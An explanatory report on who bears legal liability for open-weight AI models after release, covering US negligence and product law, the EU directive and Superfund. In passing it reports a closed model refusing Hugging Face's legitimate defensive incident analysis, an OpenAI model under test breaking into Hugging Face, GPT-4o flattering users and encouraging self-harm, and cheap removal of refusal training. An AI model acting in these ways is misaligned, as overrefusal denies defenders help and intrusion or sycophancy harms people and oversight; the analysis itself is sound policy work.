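# Who answers for a powerful AI model after its weights are released

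## What changes when model weights are released

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone may download. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful output. They hold nearly everything the model has learned, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model without the developer's help. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on a single consumer hard drive, though running the model takes far more equipment.

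Instead of releasing a model's weights, a company can offer the model as a service. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of GPT-6 and Claude private. Customers send requests over the internet, and the company runs the model and returns the answers.

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves it for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. The difference matters little for responsibility, because the weights alone are enough to run, copy and alter a model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any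 time but can never close it again.

The developer makes its last effective decision about a model on the day it publishes the weights. Other people may go on using copies for years, and some of those people will do harm. The legal question is which obligations, if any, can continue after the developer loses control of the model.

### The controls that end at release

A company that serves its own model can see and log requests, check who its customers are, and close the account of anyone who asks for help breaking into a network. It can add filters, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. If someone finds a fault, the company can change the model for all users at once or switch it off.

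These controls don't carry over to a downloaded copy. Whoever runs the copy holds the logs, if anyone keeps them, and the developer has no account to close. A developer can publish its filters with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that any user with the model can trivially disable them. Tse and colleagues observe that a corrected version helps only where people downstream adopt it, and an attacker has no reason to. Five of the eight contributors to that framework work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety. The other three work at Z.AI, which publishes the GLM series of open-weight models, so the point comes partly from a developer that has given up these controls.

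Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer recall the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Taking the file down would make the model harder to find, but every existing copy would still work.

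The developer keeps its legal rights after release. Willison reports that the Kimi K3 licence requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Moonshot could try to enforce that clause against an identifiable cloud company, but it is close to useless against an anonymous person with a copy on a private machine, and techniques for tracing copies are still immature.

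Closed models are misused too. People use prompts to get around their safeguards, and criminals resell access to them. But a developer that discovers the abuse can still act against it.

### Safeguards inside the model

Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests. This safeguard is part of the weights, so every copy includes it, but anyone who can retrain the model for a new language or trade can also train it to stop refusing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for people with access to the weights. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open-weight models,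 but added that users who host such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however robust they are.

The cost can be low. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 and kept its performance. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, which leaves developers able to raise the price of removal and no more. (Filtering dangerous material out of the training data beforehand lasts better in some fields.)

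Attackers don't each have to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because one skilled person can supply a stripped version to thousands of people who lack the skill. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed, even though OpenAI had delayed its release for extra safety tests. Some people also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on harmless, commonly used data eroded them. The person who removed the safeguards may therefore be neither the attacker nor someone who meant any harm, which makes it harder to assign blame.

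The size of the largest models offers some protection, because serving and retraining them takes expensive hardware and skill. Tse and colleagues think this concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But other companies weaken this barrier by renting out the hardware with the model already running. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Willison found seven providers selling access to the model, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Their customers may leave a record with the provider, but not with Moonshot.

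### How capable the released models are

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI tested the model's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of test.

In the first test, the model had to turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, meaning that the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared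 with 28.5 for the leading US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

That single success matters more for liability. UK AISI and CAISI infer from it that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a path through it.

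AISI estimated that closed models stay four to seven months ahead of open models in hacking ability. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and got about as far in a long simulated attack as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry places the newer GLM-5.3 at the upper end of AISI's range. The gap is shorter for general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculates that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November, matched the score of a closed model released 64 days earlier.

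Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two newer closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the most difficult simulated network AISI has built. If the lag of four to seven months held, open models of similar ability would arrive in the first half of 2027, but AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. Developers can also limit some abilities before release, while they can still decide what every copy will contain. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking ability of K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights.

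Attackers already use open models. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about software that lets AI models carry out attacks with little human help. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen an increase in AI-driven attacks since September and attributed it largely to the wide availability of such software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers trade in access to closed models, and it is unclear from the agency's phrase how many attacks relied on each. The agency also said that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

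### Benefits and marginal risk

Many benefits of openness come from the same facts that create the danger. A business that runs a model on its own machines sends no data to the developer, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the model the business depends on. Open models can also cost far less to run. At list prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek did not get as far.

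Openness also helps people whom no large company could profitably serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal. Researchers need the weights for some safety work, including much of the study of how models work internally. Outside auditors can use them to check a developer's claims about its model.

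Released weights also help defenders. In 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, the website where developers publish most open models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face first asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion. The model refused because its safeguards, unable to distinguish defenders from attackers, classified the request as hacking. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to respond to the attack.

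After Moonshot released Kimi K3, 179 AI companies urged the US government not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google and Amazon later joined them. The administration accused Moonshot of copying an American model, which Moonshot denies, but Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that the administration still backed open-weight models in general. Open releases are therefore likely to continue, which makes it more urgent to decide who answers for the results.

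A fair account of the harm has to count only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, takes the concept from Kapoor and colleagues and warns that the baseline it depends on is often hard to establish. The NCSC's findings illustrate the difficulty. If every open model vanished, some attackers would buy stolen access to closed ones, and others would go back to working by hand. The marginal risk comes from the attacks that would then happen more slowly or not at all. According to the agency's evidence, AI has mostly made attacks faster and more numerous, and has added few new methods.

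OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues object that this baseline keeps changing. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a long series of developers could each truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk grew large.

### Three obligations, and who might bear them

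Responsibility after release can mean an obligation to pay, to monitor, or to repair. Paying means compensating the people a model has harmed. Monitoring means finding out how people use the copies and noticing misuse. Repair, or remediation, means removing a hazard or reducing the damage after the event. These obligations require very different degrees of control over the copies. A company with enough money can pay for harm done with a copy it has never seen. It can hardly monitor that copy, and it cannot repair it unless the person running it cooperates, although it may be able to help protect the systems under attack.

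Several parties could bear these obligations. The developer trains and releases the model. A modifier makes a derivative model, which is any model made from the released weights by further training, editing, merging or distillation (training one model on another's output). A host stores the files or runs the model for others, as Hugging Face and the seven sellers of Kimi K3 do. A deployer builds the model into a product. The person who commits an attack is the most obviously to blame and often the hardest to find. Obligations that none of these parties meet could fall to former owners, insurers or taxpayers.

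Lawmakers have met a similar problem with oil wells and hazardous waste sites. A well's owner makes money early and has to pay for plugging it at the end. Chemicals in the ground may reach drinking water decades after the factory that dumped them has closed. By then the owner may have sold the site, gone bankrupt or dissolved, leaving neighbours or the public to bear the cost. An AI developer may likewise gain customers, reputation and investment from a release years before the worst harm occurs, and AI companies can fail quickly.

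The comparison with an abandoned well has limits. A leaking well stays in one place, where inspectors can find it and crews can plug it. Anyone can copy weights at almost no cost, and deleting one copy leaves the others. Most of the harm people fear from open models would also require a third party to misuse them deliberately, whereas a well leaks on its own, so it is less obvious that the developer should pay. And an abandoned well is useless, while a released model may still benefit people in thousands of places while someone misuses it.

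In a hypothetical case, a developer worth $5 billion releases the weights of a capable model. Someone with no connection to the company removes the safeguards, and a host distributes the modified version. Four years later, attackers use a copy in a cyberattack that costs its victims $20 billion. Even if the developer is still worth $5 billion and has to pay all of it to the victims, $15 billion of their losses remains uncompensated.

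## When a developer is liable today for what others do with its weights

The victims of that $20 billion cyberattack can collect from the developer only if a court finds it liable, and under present law it may owe them little or nothing. In the United States, liability depends mostly on tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which injured people sue for compensation, and these rules vary by state. Judges often follow the Restatements, summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, but they don't have to.

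According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. A victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of loss the law compensates. The early AI lawsuits that Ramakrishnan lists concern chatbots that companies ran as services, such as ChatGPT and Character.AI, so none of them tests these points for open weights.

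Other grounds for holding the developer liable look weaker. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, but a model that has left the developer's control doesn't act on the developer's behalf. Strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, but courts have generally refused to extend it to those who merely supply a dangerous thing.

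### The duty to strangers

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. The duty doesn't depend on a contract. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. If attackers use a developer's model in a cyberattack that cuts a hospital's power, the developer may have owed the hospital this duty even if the two had never dealt with each other.

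The closest precedent on criminal misuse is a lawsuit over the death of Robert Stevens, who inhaled anthrax that someone had sent to his workplace in the autumn of 2001. According to WFSU's *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (2008), his widow sued the federal government and the Battelle Memorial Institute for negligently storing, securing or transporting the material. The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Stevens and so could not be liable for a third party's crime. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, referred the question of duty to the Florida Supreme Court, which ruled in October 2008 that a laboratory that handles ultra-hazardous materials owes the general public a duty of reasonable care to prevent their unauthorised interception and spread.

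A victim's lawyer would argue that publishing weights is worse than leaving an anthrax laboratory unlocked, because the developer deliberately gives everyone access to something dangerous. The developer could reasonably reply that anthrax has no everyday use, whereas most people who download a model do something harmless or useful with it. Courts have also long protected ordinary commerce from suits over what customers do next. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers hold a driving licence. The Restatement (Third) of Torts advises judges to consider public policy before they let juries decide whether a shop should have screened people buying cars or guns.

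Judges can rule that a developer owes no duty of care because liability would do too much damage to the community. Ramakrishnan expects that judges may need to dismiss many misuse claims early on such grounds, but considers it indefensible to hold that developers never owe a duty. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that states have taken very different positions on whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings, and could divide in the same way over AI. Victims' chances of winning may therefore depend a good deal on where they can sue.

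The type of loss could matter even more. Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property, and it seldom covers pure economic loss, meaning money someone loses without injury to their own person or property. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a lender who relied on it lost money. New York's highest court refused the lender compensation because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants.

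This rule could remove much of the $20 billion from the case. It would still allow claims for a patient's death or a wrecked generator, and for losses that follow from damage to the claimant's own property. It would probably bar claims for sales that a shop loses because its payment provider is offline. Damages for money stolen from accounts may also be hard to recover, and lawyers would argue over whether erased data is damaged property.

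Ramakrishnan proposes to narrow the gap by recognising a duty to guard against releasing AI agents that themselves commit fraud or other intentional wrongs. The proposal does not include a general duty not to help other people cause financial loss, because then anyone who taught a future fraudster to code could be sued. It would therefore help less when a criminal directs the model than when the model commits the wrong without being directed to.

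### Whether the release was careless

If a court recognises a duty, the jury decides whether a reasonably careful developer would have released this model in this way. It should judge the release by what the developer knew or ought to have known at the time. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow the industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence. Complying with regulations normally helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win.

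The developer in the example would stress that it trained the model to refuse harmful requests and that a stranger undid this training. That defence is weaker than it sounds, because developers know that other people routinely strip refusal training from open models, and a careful developer would ask what its model can do without it. Still, Ramakrishnan hesitates over a similar case, in which a developer installs safeguards against defamation and someone else removes them. Allowing such claims might make open development too expensive to continue.

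If no available safeguard would survive the release of the weights, a plaintiff can only argue that the release itself was careless. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, doubts that negligence law covers that decision, because courts usually ask whether someone took proper precautions during an activity and rarely whether they should have engaged in it at all. Ramakrishnan's argument that it can is stronger, at least for extreme cases. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid, a judge in Britain's House of Lords, applied the same reasoning in 1951 to a cricket ground from which balls flew into the road. He said that if people couldn't play there without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there.

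Few AI models are too harmful for anyone to use, however, and a jury has to weigh the benefits of a release against its dangers. Even a model with strong hacking skills may help defenders more than attackers. A developer would present evidence such as Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 against an intruder, and would also show that comparable models were already available. The argument about marginal risk then becomes a defence in court, and it gets easier to make as the number of capable models grows.

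Negligence is easier to prove when the model itself goes wrong. If a chatbot urges a teenager to commit suicide, Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer negligence from that behaviour alone, without evidence of how the company tested the model. California has also barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Neither rule would help the victims of the cyberattack much, because the model did what the criminals told it to do.

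### The criminal's intervening act

Defendants often argue that someone else's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation between their own carelessness and the harm. Courts now tend to accept this argument only when the crime was unforeseeable. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, if the likelihood that a third party will act in a certain way is one of the reasons the defendant's conduct is negligent, the defendant can still be liable when the third party acts that way, even if the act is a crime. Without this rule, a defendant who had a duty to guard against theft could escape liability because a theft occurred.

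A developer that releases open weights will struggle to defend itself by blaming the criminals who misused the model, because the case against it is that criminals were likely to do so. Developers' own warnings about misuse also make it harder for them to argue that they didn't foresee it. But van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept", and judges sometimes describe an injury as unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

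In the running example, strangers intervene twice, first when the modifier removes the safeguards and again when the attackers use the modified model. A court could find both steps foreseeable, since people do these things to most popular open models. The four-year gap gives the developer a stronger argument, because by then attackers may have had dozens of equally capable models to choose from, and this one may have made no difference.

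### Proving which model caused the harm

Victims of a cyberattack must normally prove that it would not have happened without the developer's negligence, so they first have to identify the model. Investigators may recover the malicious code, but it may not show which model wrote it, and if the attackers ran the model on their own machines, only they had the logs. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never find out that AI was involved.

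Even if the model is identified, the developer can argue that the attackers would have succeeded with a rival's model or by hand. Britain's NCSC found that attackers using AI were mostly exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, which helps that argument. The victims must also show that carelessness in the release caused the harm. If they claim the developer tested too little, they must show that more testing would have led it to withhold the model or change it enough to prevent the attack.

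Courts relax these requirements when enforcing them would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In another case, a sailor had last been seen more than five hours before his captain learned he was missing, and the captain made no attempt at rescue. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor, but the court still awarded full damages.

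These rulings might help victims show that a careless release caused their harm, but they don't help identify which model the attackers used. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them seek damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. That method transfers badly to open models. The manufacturers had made essentially the same drug, while open models differ in ability. Nobody has reliable market shares for the models either, because people download them free and copy them privately.

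A closed model leaves much better evidence, because a court can order the company running it to hand over its logs. Ramakrishnan therefore sees a perverse incentive, since a developer may reduce its legal exposure by choosing open release, even though that is the riskier way to make a dangerous model available. But a jury is also more likely to find a developer negligent if it chose the riskier method without good reason. This discourages open release only if cases reach a jury, and many victims will fail earlier because they can't identify whose model was used.

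A developer can use its safety test results to show that it was careful. But if the results reveal a danger, victims can use them to show that the developer knew about it, and perhaps to claim punitive damages on top of compensation. A company that cared only about lawsuits might therefore prefer to test less thoroughly.

Some victims will still be able to prove their case, for example if police seize a computer with the model on it or if the attackers rented access from a provider that kept records. Claims against open-weight developers are more likely to succeed in such cases than after an ordinary anonymous attack.

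### Whether a free model is a product

Victims could also sue under product liability law, a separate set of rules for defective products. Some of these rules don't require proof of negligence, though others come close to requiring it. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought after the suicide of a Florida boy who had used Character.AI, a federal trial court held that the company's chatbot was a product. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. A Missouri appeals court has treated the Lyft app as a product, while a California trial court decided that social media platforms are not products.

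Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that treating every AI system as a product, or every one as a service, will usually be unworkable, and that the rules should depend on how a system is used and what harm it causes.

Product liability applies to those in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products, so it may not cover a developer that releases its weights for free. The Restatement does, however, include businesses that give products away to promote some other commercial activity. Ramakrishnan applies this to firms that release a model to "commoditize the complement", which means making one good cheap so that people buy more of another. A cloud company, for instance, might give away a model to sell the computing power needed to run it. Such a release is arguably a commercial distribution, though Ramakrishnan does not regard the point as settled. A release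 with no commercial motive almost certainly falls outside product liability.

Moonshot would have trouble presenting Kimi K3 as a gift under this test, because it sells access to the same model and its licence sets special terms for large resellers. A university laboratory that publishes weights for other researchers would have a much better case. Negligence law applies to both, unless a court rules that no duty of care exists.

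A victim would still have to show that the model was defective, which is hard when the harm came from criminal misuse. In many states, the jury weighs the design's risks against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible. If further training can undo any safeguard, the victim may struggle to describe a safer design that would have stopped the attack, except perhaps a model trained without certain dangerous material. In other states, the test is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the maker of fertiliser that someone had turned into a bomb, because the victims could not show that it was less safe than a farmer would expect. The same reasoning could defeat a claim over a capable model, since attackers who download one get the capabilities they expected.

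### Gifts, licences and the case for immunity

No general American rule makes open-source developers immune from liability, though many people assume they are. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) traces this assumption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from being sued for harm they caused. Choi objects that a donor's good intentions, and even large public benefits, do not remove the ordinary reasons for requiring care.

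*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025), an earlier article about conventional software, compares donated code with donated food and blood. Under the common law, giving tainted food away rather than selling it made no difference to liability. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. The comparison is persuasive on the narrow question of whether generosity excuses carelessness, but it is less helpful on misuse. Contaminated food harms the person who eats it without a criminal's involvement, while an AI model may be working exactly as intended when someone uses it to attack a third party.

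In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Atkinson, a former in-house lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes open models, finds little evidence that open generative AI benefits society more than closed AI does. Atkinson would hold both to the same legal standards, with a narrow exemption for genuine non-commercial research. But most of the article's legal analysis concerns copyright, privacy and breach of contract, so it supports equal treatment in general more than any particular ruling on negligence.

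The opposing view is that software has flourished because contracts, rather than tort suits, have governed who bears its risks. Dean Ball, writing in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, credits this arrangement with much of American innovation over the past two decades and wants to keep it for traditional software, but is less sure about AI. One of Ball's suggestions is to have AI agents negotiate contracts that divide the risk between a developer and its business customers, and to protect the developer from tort claims in return. Ball accepts that this would probably not cover catastrophes. The case against tort liability is stronger for free software, since a volunteer who earns nothing from a program cannot easily buy insurance against everything its users might do.

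But a contract binds only those who agree to it. A standard open-source licence offers the software "as is" and disclaims liability, which may well defeat a claim by a company that built a product on the model and lost money when it failed. The disclaimer has less force against an injured consumer, because courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products in the last century. It has no force against the hospital in the cyberattack, which never accepted the licence and may not have heard of the model. A commenter on Ball's essay made this objection and added that the developer can reduce the danger far more easily than a bystander can.

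A licence can still shift the cost of liability among the people who accept it. The developer could require a business that uses the model to reimburse any damages the developer has to pay, though it couldn't collect from an insolvent business or an anonymous modifier. A clause that bans hacking similarly gives the developer a claim against a user who breaks it. But the clause is no defence against claims by the user's victims, who might even cite it as proof that the developer foresaw the danger.

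### The new European rules

The European Union is about to replace its 1985 product liability law with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products without proof of fault. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro before then, so claims over those releases would normally fall under the old rules, which do not mention software. Lawyers may dispute which rules apply to copies downloaded later.

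The directive settles whether software is a product, a question that still divides American courts. Software is a product whether a customer runs it on a device or uses it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Mere source code and other information are not products. A file of weights alone does not fit clearly into either category, because it does nothing until someone combines it with other software, but a court could treat it as software or as a component of the finished system.

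The EU Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Putting such software in a public repository is not in itself commercial, but charging for it is, and IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can be as well. This line between commercial and non-commercial supply resembles the American one. A non-profit laboratory that releases weights for research should be exempt, but Moonshot's release looks commercial, and a licence that restricts large resellers may not qualify as free and open source. A company that builds a commercial product on an exempt model can be liable for the model's defects, while the laboratory that gave the model away remains exempt.

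If the directive covers a model, the manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the model on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, provided that the cause was within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, as well as authorising or consenting to someone else's modification.

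This wording makes it hard to say whether a developer still controls an open-weight model after release. The developer cannot change copies on other people's machines, which suggests that its control ended on the day of release. But an open licence permits anyone to modify the model, so a victim could argue that the developer authorised the modification that removed the safeguards. The developer would answer that a general permission to adapt the model is not consent to each change, especially if the licence forbids harmful uses. Courts have not had the chance to decide. If they accepted the victim's argument, developers who use open licences would be more exposed to claims over modified versions and could respond by writing narrower licences.

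Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available on the market, legally becomes its manufacturer. Retraining a model to help with hacking could well count as a substantial modification, because it changes what the model does and increases the risk. But making a product available on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A company that sells the retrained model would therefore take on liability for it, while a hobbyist who posts it anonymously probably would not, and might be impossible to find.

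The directive makes proof somewhat easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and where technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, they can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. This should help someone who knows which model was involved but can't explain how it works, though it offers little to a victim who doesn't know which company to sue. The directive also prevents manufacturers from excluding their liability by contract, so an "as is" clause would not defeat a claim, even by someone who had accepted it.

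Victims generally have three years to sue after they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the manufacturer placing the product on the market, or within 25 years for some personal injuries that are slow to appear. A substantially modified version gets its own ten-year period, which does not restart the period for the original. Ten years after releasing a model, the developer would therefore normally be free of new claims under the directive, even if thousands of people were still running it.

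### The $20 billion attack in both systems

Suppose $3 billion of the losses in the running example is from injuries and property damage, and the other $17 billion is lost business. In the United States, the victims could probably sue in negligence for only the $3 billion, unless a court relaxed the rule on economic loss. To win, they would have to persuade a judge that the developer owed them a duty, persuade a jury that the release was careless, and prove which model the attackers used. The attackers' crime would probably not free the developer from liability if such crimes were among the dangers that made the release careless.

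In Europe the recoverable sum could be even smaller. The directive compensates only natural persons, not companies, for injury and for certain damage to property and data, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. If private individuals had suffered $500 million of the $3 billion in losses, they could recover at most that amount under the directive. Four years after release they would be within the ten-year limit, but they would still need to show that a model was defective because criminals could misuse it after someone had altered it. The directive is better suited to cases in which a criminal exploits a security flaw in the victim's own software, where the crime does not reduce the liability of the software's manufacturer.

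Companies would have to rely on national negligence law, which the directive leaves in place and which varies by member state. The developer's $5 billion would not cover a $20 billion loss, but it might be more than enough to pay every claim a court would allow.

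## How hazardous waste law holds past polluters liable

The victims of the $20 billion attack would have to prove that the developer was careless and that its model, not a rival's, caused the damage. Americans who lived near leaking waste dumps once faced much the same task. Companies had buried chemicals for decades, often lawfully, and many of the drums had since rotted together. Congress responded in December 1980 with the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), commonly called Superfund after the trust fund it created to pay for clean-ups.

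CERCLA makes more people pay than tort law does, but it covers fewer kinds of loss. Polluters owe the cost of cleaning up, compensation for damaged natural resources and the cost of certain health studies. A neighbour with cancer or a farmer who can't sell a crop still has to sue under other laws. According to the Eleventh Circuit in *USA v. Olin Corporation* (1997), the compromise behind the final bill removed earlier provisions on personal injury. An AI law that copied CERCLA exactly would reimburse whoever cleaned up after the cyberattack, but would not cover the $17 billion of lost business.

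### From discovery to the bill

A case starts when someone reports a site or an inspector finds one. The Eighth Circuit's *U.S. v. Northeastern Pharmaceutical & Chemical Co., Inc* (1987), which lawyers call NEPACCO after the company, began with an anonymous tip to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in October 1979 about a farm in Missouri. In July 1971 a supervisor at NEPACCO's plant had helped dump about 85 drums of waste into a trench there. Investigators found that the drums had deteriorated badly and that samples contained high concentrations of dioxin, which is toxic in very small doses.

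EPA or a state assesses such a site and scores the danger it poses. Gómez (2025) described the later steps in *Superfund*, testimony to the Senate for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A site with a high enough score can go on the National Priorities List after public comment. EPA or the polluters then study the contamination and compare remedies. EPA chooses a remedy, engineers design it and contractors build it. Someone may have to run pumps and test the water for years afterwards. EPA can take the site off the list once it and the state agree that no more work is needed.

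EPA also looks for people to pay. The U.S. Code's *§ 9607. Liability* lists four classes of responsible party:

- the present owner or operator of the site;
- anyone who owned or operated it when the waste was disposed of there;
- anyone who arranged for their waste to go there, typically a manufacturer that paid a contractor to take it away (lawyers call this party an arranger);
- any transporter who accepted the waste and chose the site.

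If a site may pose an imminent and substantial danger, the government can order these parties to address the danger or ask a court to order them to. EPA can also do the work with money from the fund and sue them for what it spent, plus interest. Anyone who has paid can sue other responsible parties for contribution, and the judge divides the costs using whatever "equitable factors" the judge considers appropriate, such as how involved each party was in handling the waste.

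### Liability for the whole bill

CERCLA's liability provisions don't contain the words "strict" or "joint and several". The Senate deleted them shortly before passing the bill. Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the bill, welcomed the deletion because joint and several liability could impose massive costs on companies that had contributed almost nothing to the harm.

The Southern District of Ohio's *United States v. Chem-Dyne Corp.* (1983) was the first important ruling on what the deletion meant. About 289 companies had produced or transported the waste at the Chem-Dyne treatment plant, and the government sued 24 of them. Some of the chemicals had mixed, and nobody could tell whose waste had reached the groundwater. The defendants asked for an early ruling that each was liable only for its own share.

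Judge Carl Rubin refused. The bill's sponsors had explained that they wanted judges to decide case by case under the common law, and that they had kept strict liability by referring to a water pollution statute that courts already read as imposing it. Under the common law, a defendant who can show a reasonable basis for dividing the harm pays only for the part it caused. If the harm can't be divided, each defendant owes all of it. The defendant must prove that the harm can be divided, so the polluter usually loses when the evidence is gone. Federal appeals courts across the country adopted Rubin's approach.

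The Fourth Circuit's *U.S. v. Monsanto Co* (1988) shows how little the government then had to prove. Two men had rented four acres near Columbia, South Carolina, to a chemical company for $200 a month. A related firm stacked more than 7,000 drums of other companies' waste there without keeping an inventory. The drums leaked, and the chemicals caught fire and exploded. In 1977 a toxic cloud put twelve firefighters in hospital. The landowners said they had not known about the waste until that year, but the court held them liable because they had owned the land when the drums arrived. They could not use the statute's narrow defence for harm caused solely by an unrelated third party, because they had a lease with the company and had taken no precautions.

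Monsanto and two other manufacturers argued that nobody had shown that their own waste had leaked. The court held that finding substances like those in their waste at the site was enough, unless they could prove that all of their waste was gone before the leak. It also refused to divide the cost by volume, reasoning that a few pints of some chemicals could cause a disaster while a million gallons of others might mix harmlessly. All five defendants were liable for the full $1,813,624 still owed.

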